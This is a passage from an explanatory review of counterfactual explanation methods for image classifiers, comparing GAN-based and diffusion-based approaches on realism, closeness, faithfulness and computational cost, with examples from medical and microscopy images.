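The step size is η, and the process stops when the output reaches the target. The method needs no distance penalty and works with a ready-made generator. Separate models then estimate how much each labelled property has changed, for example whether a face now appears to wear glasses. Like a residual, these scores show what changed but not which changes affected f. Goldwasser and Hooker demonstrated the method on digits and faces, and aimed more for ease of use than for the best possible images.

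### Realism, closeness and faithfulness

Researchers usually give separate scores for flipping the classifier's decision, staying close to the original image and looking realistic, as *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) does. Faithfulness to the classifier needs its own test, because a method can do well on all three and still show changes that f ignores, as Singla and colleagues' generator did when it removed pacemakers.

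Improving one of these qualities can make another worse. A real tumour may displace the tissue around it, so a realistic counterfactual has to change that tissue too, which takes it further from the original. If f responds only to a bright spot in the tumour, the displaced tissue also makes the explanation less faithful, because a viewer may think it influenced f's output. Kelly and colleagues avoid this by changing only a small area, but the resulting image may not resemble anything a doctor has seen.

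Counterfactuals made with a diffusion model can still contain adversarial patterns. The diffusion method ACE passes the gradient of f through steps that add and remove noise, which Bender and colleagues explain should keep the image from moving in adversarial directions. But ACE had the smallest share of changes in the classifier's prediction that carried over to an imitation of the classifier, among the four methods they tested on tissue images.

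The methods also differ in how much work they need.

| Method | For a new classifier | For each image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | no retraining | one pass through the generator |
| GANterfactual and GANMEX | retrain the generator | one pass through the generator |
| StylEx | retrain the generator and find the properties again | one generated image per property |
| Ilanchezian and colleagues' diffusion method | train a robust second classifier | many denoising steps |
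| Latent-space attack | no retraining | repeated gradient steps |
| Kelly and colleagues' method | find the decisive pixels again | repeated runs of f |

Speed is the clearest reason to choose a translation network over a diffusion model. Ilanchezian and colleagues' diffusion method took 1.14 minutes per retinal photograph, so 10,000 photographs would take about eight days on the same graphics card. Zhao's StarGAN took a fraction of a second per image, although its images were much smaller. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also describes diffusion methods as strong but says they need more computation. Speed matters when researchers want to search thousands of image pairs for a recurring difference.

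A translation network also suits classes that look alike and differ mainly in texture, colour or brightness, provided there are enough images of each to train it. The fly synapses met these conditions, and copying the changed regions back into the original images then tested whether they affected the classifier. Murtaza still chose a CycleGAN design in 2026, partly because an earlier GAN method produced images that didn't line up with the originals and so marked false differences. Speed hardly matters, however, when the task is to explain how a classifier already in use responds to a single patient's scan. A guided diffusion model or Kelly and colleagues' search is then the better choice, because it uses that classifier's responses to the scan.
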